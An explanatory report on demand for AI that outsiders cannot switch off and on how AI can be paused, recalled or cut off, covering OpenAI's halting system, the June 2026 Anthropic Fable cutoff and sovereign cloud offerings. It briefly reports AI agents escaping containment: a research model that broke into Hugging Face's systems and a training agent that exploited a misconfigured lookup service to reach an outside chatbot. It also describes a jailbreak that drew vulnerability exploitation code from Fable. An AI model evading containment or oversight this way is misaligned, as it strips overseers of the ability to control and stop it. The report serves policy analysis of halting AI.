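# Demand for AI that cannot be shut down, and what it does to the ability to halt AI

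## What does it take to halt an AI system, and what would make one shutdown-proof?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A developer produces them by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, a process called training. Once training ends, computers load the weights and use them to answer requests. Most people use models through hosted services such as ChatGPT, where the company keeps the weights on machines it runs or rents and customers send questions over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these "open-weight" models without asking the developer.

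Halting AI means stopping its training or use by order or agreement. Some researchers and officials worry that an advanced system could do enormous damage or escape its makers' control, and want governments to be able to stop it. Meanwhile, many governments and firms rely on AI run by foreign companies and want systems that no outsider can switch off. If enough of them get such systems, an order to halt AI might no longer stop the systems it is meant to stop.

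A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing new models. OpenAI, for instance, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026 and started again on October 1. A recall withdraws a model that people are already using. For example, a regulator might find that a popular chatbot gave workable help with a biological weapon and order its maker to take that version out of service. In a cutoff, a government or company ends particular customers' access to a service that may keep running for everyone else, as when a company closes all its accounts in one foreign country. Some customers experienced a cutoff in June 2026. Protection bought against a cutoff can also block a pause or a recall.

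### The chain an AI service depends on

A hosted AI service needs model weights, a developer to maintain it, a cloud company's servers, the chips inside them, electricity, a network connection and, if it is commercial, a way to take payment. Somebody can interfere with any of these, though how quickly varies widely.

The developer can usually halt an AI system the fastest. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke their access, update its safeguards, or discontinue it. The model's weights are a file, which can't be switched off. Whoever holds a copy can delete it, but any other copy still works, and copying is easy. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026), which is the capacity of an ordinary portable drive.

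A cloud company can suspend an AI developer's servers without the developer's consent, and can do so quickly once it decides that its contract or a court order allows it. The halt lasts until the developer, if it kept the weights, finds another cloud company willing to rent it chips.

A handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, so chip makers could stop AI's growth over months and years by refusing to supply more. They have very little control over existing AI, because installed chips keep working even if their maker objects. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a licence. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded dozens of possible measures by technical readiness and put control through chip hardware in the lowest grade, for ideas that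 lack even a functional prototype.

Disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power immediately stops the AI systems running there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders could check this from the building's power draw, and perhaps with thermal imaging. Everything else in the building also stops, which is a serious objection if a hospital's records are kept in the same building as the AI servers. Operators can instead unplug only the AI machines and let inspectors watch by camera. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists power generation and distribution among an advanced AI system's "survival dependencies", the things it needs to operate worldwide.

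An internet provider can disconnect a site within minutes, but a model that serves people in the same building or over a private network will keep running. Cutting off payments is the slowest method. A bank or card network that refuses to serve a company will eventually deprive it of funds, but has no leverage over a system that a government runs for its own staff.

It is unclear whether anyone has the legal power to use these links to halt AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies six places where someone could intervene in a running AI agent, a program that acts on other systems as well as answering questions. It found no legal instrument in force for three of them (the servers, the computing hardware and the power supply). To shut down an agent at one of those three, a government would presumably have to rely on general emergency or police powers.

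To stop a service, someone needs to cut off only one thing that it depends on and cannot replace. A seller who promises that the service will keep running has to secure everything it depends on, or at least everything controlled by the authority the buyer fears. So "shutdown-proof" means little unless the seller specifies whose attempts the service can withstand. For example, if a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer cannot shut it down, but the local electricity company still can.

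### Halts inside one company, and halts across many

OpenAI has described how it stops its own models. In July 2026, one of its research models got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement dated November 18, 2026, describes the safeguards the company now uses. One is a central system that tracks research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

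*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI can halt a research job. Monitoring software sends the job's identification number to a central system. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the models finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. Stored copies of old permissions can delay this by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If the central system breaks, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request by default. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised set-up, which the company says it can already take offline.

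When OpenAI's control system fails, the models stop by default. A shutdown-proof model needs the opposite default, so that it keeps running when it loses contact with the authority that might stop it.

The 35 seconds also start only once a person or monitoring program decides to act. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that on September 20 an agent in training exploited a misconfigured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. A faster switch shortens only the time between the decision and the halt. This delay occurred even with one owner, one set of machines and no one arguing against stopping the job.

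When several companies are developing AI, the main difficulty is getting them all to decide to halt. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended some of its frontier training, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that its rival Anthropic saw no need to do the same. OpenAI's safety policy promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its critical level of risk until adequate safeguards exist, but Fortune (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary commitment, and it doesn't bind other companies. OpenAI also says it will advocate compatible international approaches to determining when and how development should slow or stop, but this is a proposal rather than an existing rule.

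To pause large training runs, states would need much more than a rule. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare such a pause to a tax system, which needs a tax code, a way to collect the money, and audits. Countries ignore a rule without enforcement, and enforcement without audits encourages hidden cheating. Also, not every dangerous system runs on a machine that someone can find. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off works well for a model on known infrastructure, but much less well once the activity spans several systems and organisations, or supports services that people cannot do without.

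*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Californian nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have levels, so that a small emergency would not require stopping everything. A full halt might start with an emergency response, followed by a short pause of months or years and then a long moratorium. Such infrastructure would provide the missing collective halting ability, which is the capacity of governments and companies, acting together, to stop an AI activity everywhere it matters.

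Barnett and Scher believe that AI development on its present course will probably end in human extinction. Someone who rejects that view could still want the switch, since building it commits nobody to using it, and it would also help against terrorism or a runaway system. Barnett and Scher propose that many countries hold the switch together, to address the worry about authoritarian abuse. A buyer in a smaller country may not find this very reassuring, because if one great power ends up holding the switch, it will look much like a cutoff on a larger scale.

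The Off Switch does not exist. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, even just within the United States. They also asked how far AI could spread before an Off Switch became infeasible, and sales of shutdown-proof AI bear most directly on that question. Barnett and colleagues found that most published plans for a halt depend on at least some technology at the lowest grade of readiness.

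### Training, hosted models and published weights

How hard it is to halt AI depends heavily on which activity one is trying to stop. Training is the easiest to halt. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) to train, by Barnett's figures, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Pausing training also takes no service away from anyone, because nobody yet depends on the model being trained.

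This advantage is shrinking. The computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year, according to estimates Barnett collects, and such a wide range is hard to plan around. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

The owner of a hosted model can take it offline almost at once, but making the stop complete and lasting is harder. The finished model can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs, so authorities who want to be sure that nobody is using it have to watch small clusters as well as giant ones. Deleting every copy is difficult because ordinary training spreads copies over many machines and saves intermediate versions along the way. Even a developer that had erased them all might be unable to prove it to a suspicious foreign government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. By the time a model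 is in use, customers have also built their work around it and will object to losing it.

An AI model is hardest to halt once its weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no one can roll back all existing copies of a model once the public can download it. The host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install a fix. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer cannot see what people do with the model either. California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have required a full shutdown to cover a model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore focuses on what happens before release and suggests opening access in stages, for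 example to vetted researchers first.

A recall of published weights would still reduce their use. Download sites could remove the files, large cloud companies could refuse to run them, and most law-abiding firms would probably switch to another model, but determined users would keep their copies. How much this matters depends on what those copies can do. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Barnett would let existing models keep running under a halt because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous, but he fears that someone will publish a model that is.

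### Moving the switch and removing it

A buyer who wants protection against being shut off from abroad has two options. One is to transfer the power to stop the system to another authority, usually the buyer or the buyer's government. The other is to build the system so that no single authority can stop it. Sellers can describe both as AI that nobody can turn off, but the two have very different effects on the ability to coordinate a halt.

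Suppose a country's tax office wants to use a particular model to answer letters. A foreign company developed the model, sells access to it as a service, and has also published the weights.

If the tax office subscribes to the service, the foreign company can stop it at any moment. That company's government can also stop it by pressuring the company, and its cloud supplier can do so by suspending the servers. The tax office's own government can forbid the office's staff to use the model but has no power over the model itself. A collective halt is simplest under this arrangement because one order in one country stops the service for every customer in the world, which is also what the tax office fears.

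If the tax office instead downloads the weights and runs them in a national data centre, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and the developer's government can only apply slow pressure, for instance by blocking replacement chips. The tax office's own government can order the data centre to stop, and the electricity supplier can cut the power. A worldwide halt is still possible, and could be nearly as quick as before, but it now needs that government's consent. If it refuses, other states can only try persuasion, sanctions or sabotage.

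Last, suppose that the tax office sends its letters to an ownerless network, in which many independent computers in different countries run the model under shared software and pass the work among themselves. A tax office that cares about confidentiality would not do this, but other users might. The developer has no control over the network. Each participant can turn off one machine, and each government can seize the machines it finds on its own territory, but the rest take over the work. The tax office's own government cannot stop the network any more than a foreign one can, even if it later decides to join a halt. The machines still need chips, electricity and an internet connection, so a large group of states working together could severely restrict the network. But they would have to find the machines one by one, because there is no operator they could order to shut it down.

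## Who wants AI that outsiders cannot switch off, and what do they pay for it?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everybody. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was open to the public and stayed off for 19 days. Politicians in several countries said they could no longer rely on American AI, and companies that sell alternatives reported a rush of enquiries. Judging by spending in the following months, customers will pay less for protection against such a shutdown than these reactions suggested.

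### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government then learned of their report.

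On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals under export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company still complied, and disabled both models for all customers.

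The order covered people by nationality, not location, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign countries. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle had to lose access, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees, but an American in Toronto did not. A company can guess a user's country from their network address, but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

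Many requests also don't come from an identifiable person. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that businesses build AI models into their own tools, which send requests to Anthropic automatically. One sales program might serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to sort its staff by citizenship and block foreign nationals, which was impossible in one evening. The article describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

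The government had ordered a cutoff, and the result was a recall. Its apparent reason, that someone had found a way to misuse the model, was also one a safety regulator might give. Whether Washington acts out of caution or to apply pressure makes little difference to a customer in Paris, because either way the service stops and the French government has no say.

The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, which included giving the government early access to some future models. Before Fable returned, OpenAI had released its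 new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 organisations at first and shared their names with the government at its request, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). OpenAI's other customers were therefore also waiting on the government.

### Enquiries, speeches and sales

The cutoff works as a rough experiment on demand, because it was sudden and made an abstract risk real. But it was a mild test. Fable had been available for three days, so few companies had built much on it. Anthropic's other models kept running, and most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. A cutoff of every American model would presumably have provoked a much stronger reaction.

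The companies with the most to gain reported the most interest. Cohere, a Toronto developer, sells models that customers can run in their own data centres. In BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses that wanted to diversify, and many from governments outside the US and China that were worried about their own access. Augure, a smaller Toronto company, also reported a large increase in requests. BetaKit did not report any sales for either company. Sending an enquiry takes little effort, and some of these may have been requests for advice, since Pineau also mentioned investors seeking advice.

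Within four days of the order, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected responses from four European countries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it.

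Most of the large sums mentioned at the time came from plans that began before the cutoff. Four days after the order, Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, wrote that Mistral, the leading French developer, was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. The cutoff is unlikely to have started talks that were reported so soon afterwards. Cohere had announced in April that it was buying the German company Aleph Alpha, in a deal that Nolan reports will value the combined company at around $20 billion. The European Commission had published its plan for technological independence on June 3. Investors and officials were worried about dependence on the US before June. The cutoff may have helped them close deals or pass laws, but that is hard to establish from announcements.

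Usage data offer a better test. OpenRouter is a platform where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account, and it publishes how many tokens (the fragments of text by which companies measure AI use) each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked these figures through June:

| Week | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
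| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost about three percentage points, mostly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. On this reading, customers who lost Fable moved to a model that Washington cannot withdraw.

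The second week is a poor starting point because Fable's launch had inflated Anthropic's share. Compared with the week before the launch, the loss is only 1.5 percentage points. Total traffic was also growing fast, and Anthropic's own traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week, before Fable launched, to 5.6 trillion in the last week, without Fable. The zeros for GLM can't be right, since an older GLM model handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June according to the same analysis, which would be nearly 2% of all traffic.

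The bigger problem is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable's price. Developers who like cheap models would have tried it anyway. Chinese models were already popular on the platform. In the week of the order, the four most-used models all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also gained share after the order, and anyone who moved there still depended on an American company.

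### Price as a rival explanation

The cutoff order Anthropic received didn't stop more American businesses from becoming its customers. The best spending data come from Ramp, a payments company that can see what its American business customers buy. In June, the month of the cutoff, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. It rose again in July, while OpenAI's share was nearly flat in both months. Fable never became as popular as earlier flagship models, but these figures are a reason to doubt that the cutoff was the cause.

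However, they did not buy much Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in Fable's first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Willison (2026) lists a lower spending share for Fable from Ramp, 8.0% in July, but the ten models on that list add up to only 63%, so the two percentages are probably shares of different totals.

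Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, blames the price. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026), while Sol costs $5 and $30. In Hammond's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026), analysts and investors also blame the price, and add that older models can do most of what businesses need. They consider political uncertainty less important than price and performance.

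Customers' spending provides a way to check this. Anthropic released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, in late July, and within about a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable. A customer who moved from Fable to Opus 5, or to Sol, saved money but gained no protection from the US government. Customers who mainly feared another order would have moved to a supplier outside the government's reach, and few American firms did. In June, 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 93.2% also used Anthropic.

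Price may not be the only factor in Fable's sales. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which Kharazian thinks has put some businesses off. (Hammond attributes the data rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic described them on June 12 as its own safeguard.) The new filter also annoys programmers by refusing innocent requests. The cutoff could therefore have hurt sales indirectly, by making Fable a slightly worse product, even if no customer feared another cutoff.

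Anthropic's total revenue also does not suggest that customers left in large numbers. Hammond reports that its growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's action, and then rebounded. By July, revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, though investors had hoped for more.

This is stronger evidence about American firms than about foreign ones. For a company in Ohio, an order from Washington is a nuisance from its own government, which its owners can lobby or vote against. A ministry in Warsaw has neither option, and Ramp's data do not cover it. Governments also buy slowly, through tenders and budgets, so even a determined ministry might have bought little by the autumn.

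For private firms, keeping the ability to switch between hosted models is cheaper than buying their own system. Info-Tech Research Group, which advises companies on technology, told clients that they should be able to move their work between models and should include the risk of a government withdrawal when they assess any AI vendor. A firm with accounts at two hosted services is fairly safe if one of them loses a model, but it has no protection against an order that halts both. If most firms respond to cutoffs this way, they do little to weaken anyone's ability to halt AI.

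### A prosecutor's email and a military contract

Another cutoff had alarmed buyers before the June order. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

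The court changed supplier because just one man lost his email. It had a better reason to move than most of Fable's users did, because the US government had singled it out as an opponent and could be expected to do so again. Fable's customers were caught up in a dispute about a jailbreak that had nothing to do with them. Office software is also much easier to replace than a leading AI model, because good alternatives exist.

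The US military has also worried about losing AI, in its case through the actions of a supplier. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and government lawyers argued that it might disable its models or change their behaviour during a military operation if it believed that someone was crossing its limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this because it had no access to the models once they were running on the military's systems.

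The two sides were arguing about different powers, the contractual right to forbid a use and the technical ability to stop a system. A contract can forbid a use without giving the vendor any way to prevent it, and a vendor with remote access could stop a system whatever the contract says. The Pentagon wanted to be free of both constraints. It wanted to control shutdown itself rather than leave it to a supplier, though as part of the government it was not trying to escape government control. Any other defence ministry would probably want the same, and most would also have to worry about the supplier's government.

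### Whether buyers are right to worry

Nick Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks that Europeans have overreacted. Reiners describes the June order as the administration's hasty response to a supposed jailbreak when it had no other tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, Reiners argues, it could do so without requiring America's most profitable companies to turn away customers. Washington also has commercial reasons for restraint. It wants allies to build on American technology and knows that restrictions push buyers towards competitors, which is partly why it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025.

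This is a good argument against expecting deliberate blackmail. It is less reassuring about cutoffs in general, because customers lost the model in June even though no one had set out to punish them. If one jailbreak report can lead to a worldwide shutdown within days, a buyer has to consider how often such reports will appear, and White House goodwill does not help much with that. Anthropic itself expects people to find more jailbreaks.

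Reiners also concedes a lot to those who are worried. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of AI hardware and materials, and its senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. The official did not get any guarantees. The US has since tightened controls on leading models, and Reiners wants Washington to offer the guarantees. Europe thus first asked its existing supplier for a promise, which would have been far cheaper than building a substitute. Some of the demand for independent AI exists because buyers could not get reliable access to AI that depends on a foreign supplier.

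### How much demand, and at what price?

The most quoted measure of demand is the number of government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, in which a government wants the AI's models, hardware or data under domestic control. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted about 40 such projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. All of this growth came before the June cutoff.

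The count of 130 includes efforts with aims other than building AI that foreigners can't switch off. Chavez finds that governments are responding to six pressures, and only one is the need to keep services running through a disruption. The others include protecting data from foreign courts, developing local industry and preserving national languages. India's programme, for example, pays for models in Indian languages and gives researchers subsidised computing power, while American chips remain central to the country's AI. A Hindi chatbot project and a national data centre each count as one. Fear of a cutoff clearly matters to many of these governments, but we can't tell from the count how many, or how much they are spending because of it.

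The largest revenue figure is for Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. That implies total revenue of about $214 billion. Nvidia has since reported $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, so the sovereign AI figure must date from when the company was smaller. The paper also reports public information on Nvidia-supported "AI factories" in 25 countries.

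Most of the $30 billion pays for computing power that these countries would otherwise have had to rent abroad. The cost of protection is the difference between the total and what renting would have cost, and I know of no good estimate of it. The buyers also still depend on the US for their next chips, and may need its permission to expand. American export controls badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

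Sovereign cloud services run on servers under local legal or operational control. Their price should in principle be a clearer measure of what customers pay for AI that outsiders cannot switch off. American cloud companies now sell these services widely, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that they cost more than ordinary cloud services and are more complicated to operate. Even a precise price difference would be hard to interpret, since customers are also paying for privacy and legal compliance.

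Surveys suggest plenty of interest. In a survey the research firm Gartner published in November 2025, 61% of technology chiefs in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. But their answers don't commit them to buying anything, and the EU's own plans are more modest. Nolan reports that under the Commission's June proposal, only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The Commission also hopes for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, AI and software, but has not confirmed who will pay.

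Some buyers, such as a ministry that picks Mistral for its independence, accept models that lag behind the American ones. Judging by Fable's sales, many routine jobs don't need the best model, so the lower quality matters little for them. It would matter more in cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses.

Other buyers may pay nothing extra. GLM-5.2 is far cheaper per token than Fable, and its weights are public. *Quantitative Analysis* found that GLM uses about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needs 16,000, and a firm that runs its own copy also needs machines and staff, so the saving is smaller than the list price suggests. Still, a company could choose such a model purely to cut costs and end up with one that its developer cannot recall, so AI that is hard to halt can spread even if hardly anyone is willing to pay for that feature.

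### Which authority the buyers fear

Nearly all the buyers described so far fear somebody in particular, usually the US government or an American supplier, and are content to remain under their own country's law. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Nolan that customers can run its models on machines with no internet connection, where Cohere cannot revoke the service. Neither Cohere nor Canada can then stop a German bank from using the models, but a German court can still order it to stop. Such buyers include governments in perhaps dozens of countries, as well as banks, hospitals and other firms that handle sensitive work.

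Unlike the bank, a government that buys the same product has no court or regulator above it that could reliably make it stop. But it may not want to defy a worldwide halt, and might even help organise one.

Buyers who want to escape every authority, including their own government, are much harder to count. They might include criminals, dissidents under repressive governments, and people who object on principle to anyone controlling what software they run. The figures for government projects, Nvidia's sales and business spending don't measure this group. Its share of current spending is probably tiny, since governments and large companies account for most of the money and have little reason to evade their own authority. But buyers in this group don't announce tenders or answer surveys, and if they use models with published weights, they may need to buy only a computer.

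## What is on sale, and would it keep running after an order to stop?

Buyers who fear a cutoff can choose products ranging from American cloud services with European staff to computing time on strangers' machines. Most of these products give some protection against a cutoff by a foreign government, but almost none against one by the buyer's own government.

Suppose a European health agency buys one of them, and one of three orders follows. The US government might order American companies to stop serving the agency. The agency's own government might order it to switch its AI off. Or a large group of states, including the US, China and the other states that make chips or host most data centres, might agree to halt AI and each order everyone under its authority to comply. The agency's government might or might not join them.

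### Clouds that American companies still run

The three big American cloud companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), all sell "sovereign" clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues sort these by how much the American company is involved in running them. In the least independent version, the company owns and operates everything, and adds software that keeps data in the customer's region. Microsoft's customers can hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time, which leaves Microsoft with data it can't read. This protects the data but doesn't keep a service running. If the health agency held the only keys, it could lock Microsoft out of its records, but it couldn't make Microsoft's servers process them.

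Amazon has gone further with its AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which EU residents run on machines separate from Amazon's other clouds. According to Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe*, the cloud could operate indefinitely even if it lost contact with the rest of the world. That would help if a cable were cut, but Amazon owns the cloud through German subsidiaries, and the US government can give Amazon orders. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore consider its legal protection narrower than that of clouds with local owners.

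The law firm Greenberg Traurig studied this question for the Dutch government and concluded in February, with qualifications, that US sanctions were unlikely to lead to a suspension, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026). The firm studied only the law, not Amazon's technical arrangements. Its conclusion also concerned sanctions, which usually name a person or organisation. The order that took Fable offline four months later came under export-control law, which can cover every foreigner at once.

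Microsoft and Amazon have both promised to fight suspension orders. One of the five commitments Microsoft (2025) made to Europe was to uphold Europe's digital resilience whatever happened in trade or geopolitics. Fortune reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available" if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud. If Microsoft were losing in court, European partners could use a copy of its code stored in Switzerland.

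Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* why such promises can't guarantee service. Once the US Treasury sanctions someone, American firms can't legally keep doing business with them, even under an existing contract. A firm can sue, but it has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic objected to the June order but still switched its models off immediately. Meinhardt and colleagues read the pledges as an implicit admission that American law still applies to these clouds, since a company outside US jurisdiction would have no orders to contest.

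AWS's contract commits it to use "all legally valid efforts" to challenge demands for customers' data that conflict with EU law. If it still has to comply, it will disclose only the minimum. A company can limit how much data it hands over, but it has less room for compromise when ordered to stop a service.

Chavez thinks the pledges can still slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it. But customers may struggle to find out what happened. After the International Criminal Court's prosecutor was sanctioned and lost his email, Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected him. Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, following reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose all service.

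The Swiss copy is the most practical of Microsoft's promises, but it is untested. Partners would need engineers who could run the code at short notice, and machines to run it on. The code for a cloud also may not include the weights of the AI models customers use through it, and another company may own those weights.

An American-run sovereign cloud therefore stops if the US government orders it to, and that is the order most of its customers worry about. It also stops if the customer's own government orders it to, since the data centres and staff are in that government's territory or elsewhere in the EU. A collective halt would be about as easy as with an ordinary cloud, because a few companies could carry out the order.

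### Local operators and disconnected machines

Some customers can buy cloud services that a local company runs on American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's. Bleu, a joint venture between French telecoms and IT services firms, does the same with Microsoft's. S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the highest French security qualification for clouds, in December 2025, and Bleu has sought it too. The arrangement is mainly meant to block American demands for data, but it also changes the effect of a cutoff, because Washington can't simply order Thales to switch off its servers in France. It can still order Google to stop sending software, updates and technical help.

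The cloud would then keep running for a while on the software it already had. Google would no longer help fix newly discovered security flaws, which would soon worry a hospital or ministry. It isn't clear whether the local engineers could maintain such a complicated system for a year.

A local operator might also give in to a threat. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, according to Chavez, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised its proposal. MBaer was already in serious trouble in Switzerland, so a healthy company might hold out longer. But any operator that needs dollars or American customers could still be threatened with losing them.

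The most protected clouds have no connection to their American provider's global network, and some have no connection to the internet. Local staff with security clearances manage them, usually for defence or intelligence agencies. Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell such systems. DNeX operates one in Malaysia, and AWS supplies Britain's intelligence agencies. An American engineer can't log in to a disconnected system to turn it off, so it would keep running after an order from Washington, at least at first.

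Meinhardt and colleagues question how disconnected some of these clouds are. They write that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a cutoff because their systems are so closely integrated with those of American suppliers. Even a fully isolated cloud needs someone to bring in updates by hand, and its AI models don't change between updates.

The customer's own government can easily stop a disconnected cloud, since that government is usually the customer. Other states would have more trouble, because they would need that government's agreement and a way to check that it had complied. Many of these installations are secret, and other states can hardly verify the shutdown of a data centre they don't know about.

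### Europe's four levels of protection

The European Union wants to set rules for what public bodies may buy. When the European Commission presented the plan in June, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The plan's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance and require public bodies to use higher levels for more sensitive work, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely also count as cloud services, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

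The annex to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) requires a level 1 provider to have a legal establishment in the EU and to keep its equipment and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. Providers assess themselves, and European subsidiaries of American companies can qualify. According to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), about 70% of public-sector activities would fall at this level.

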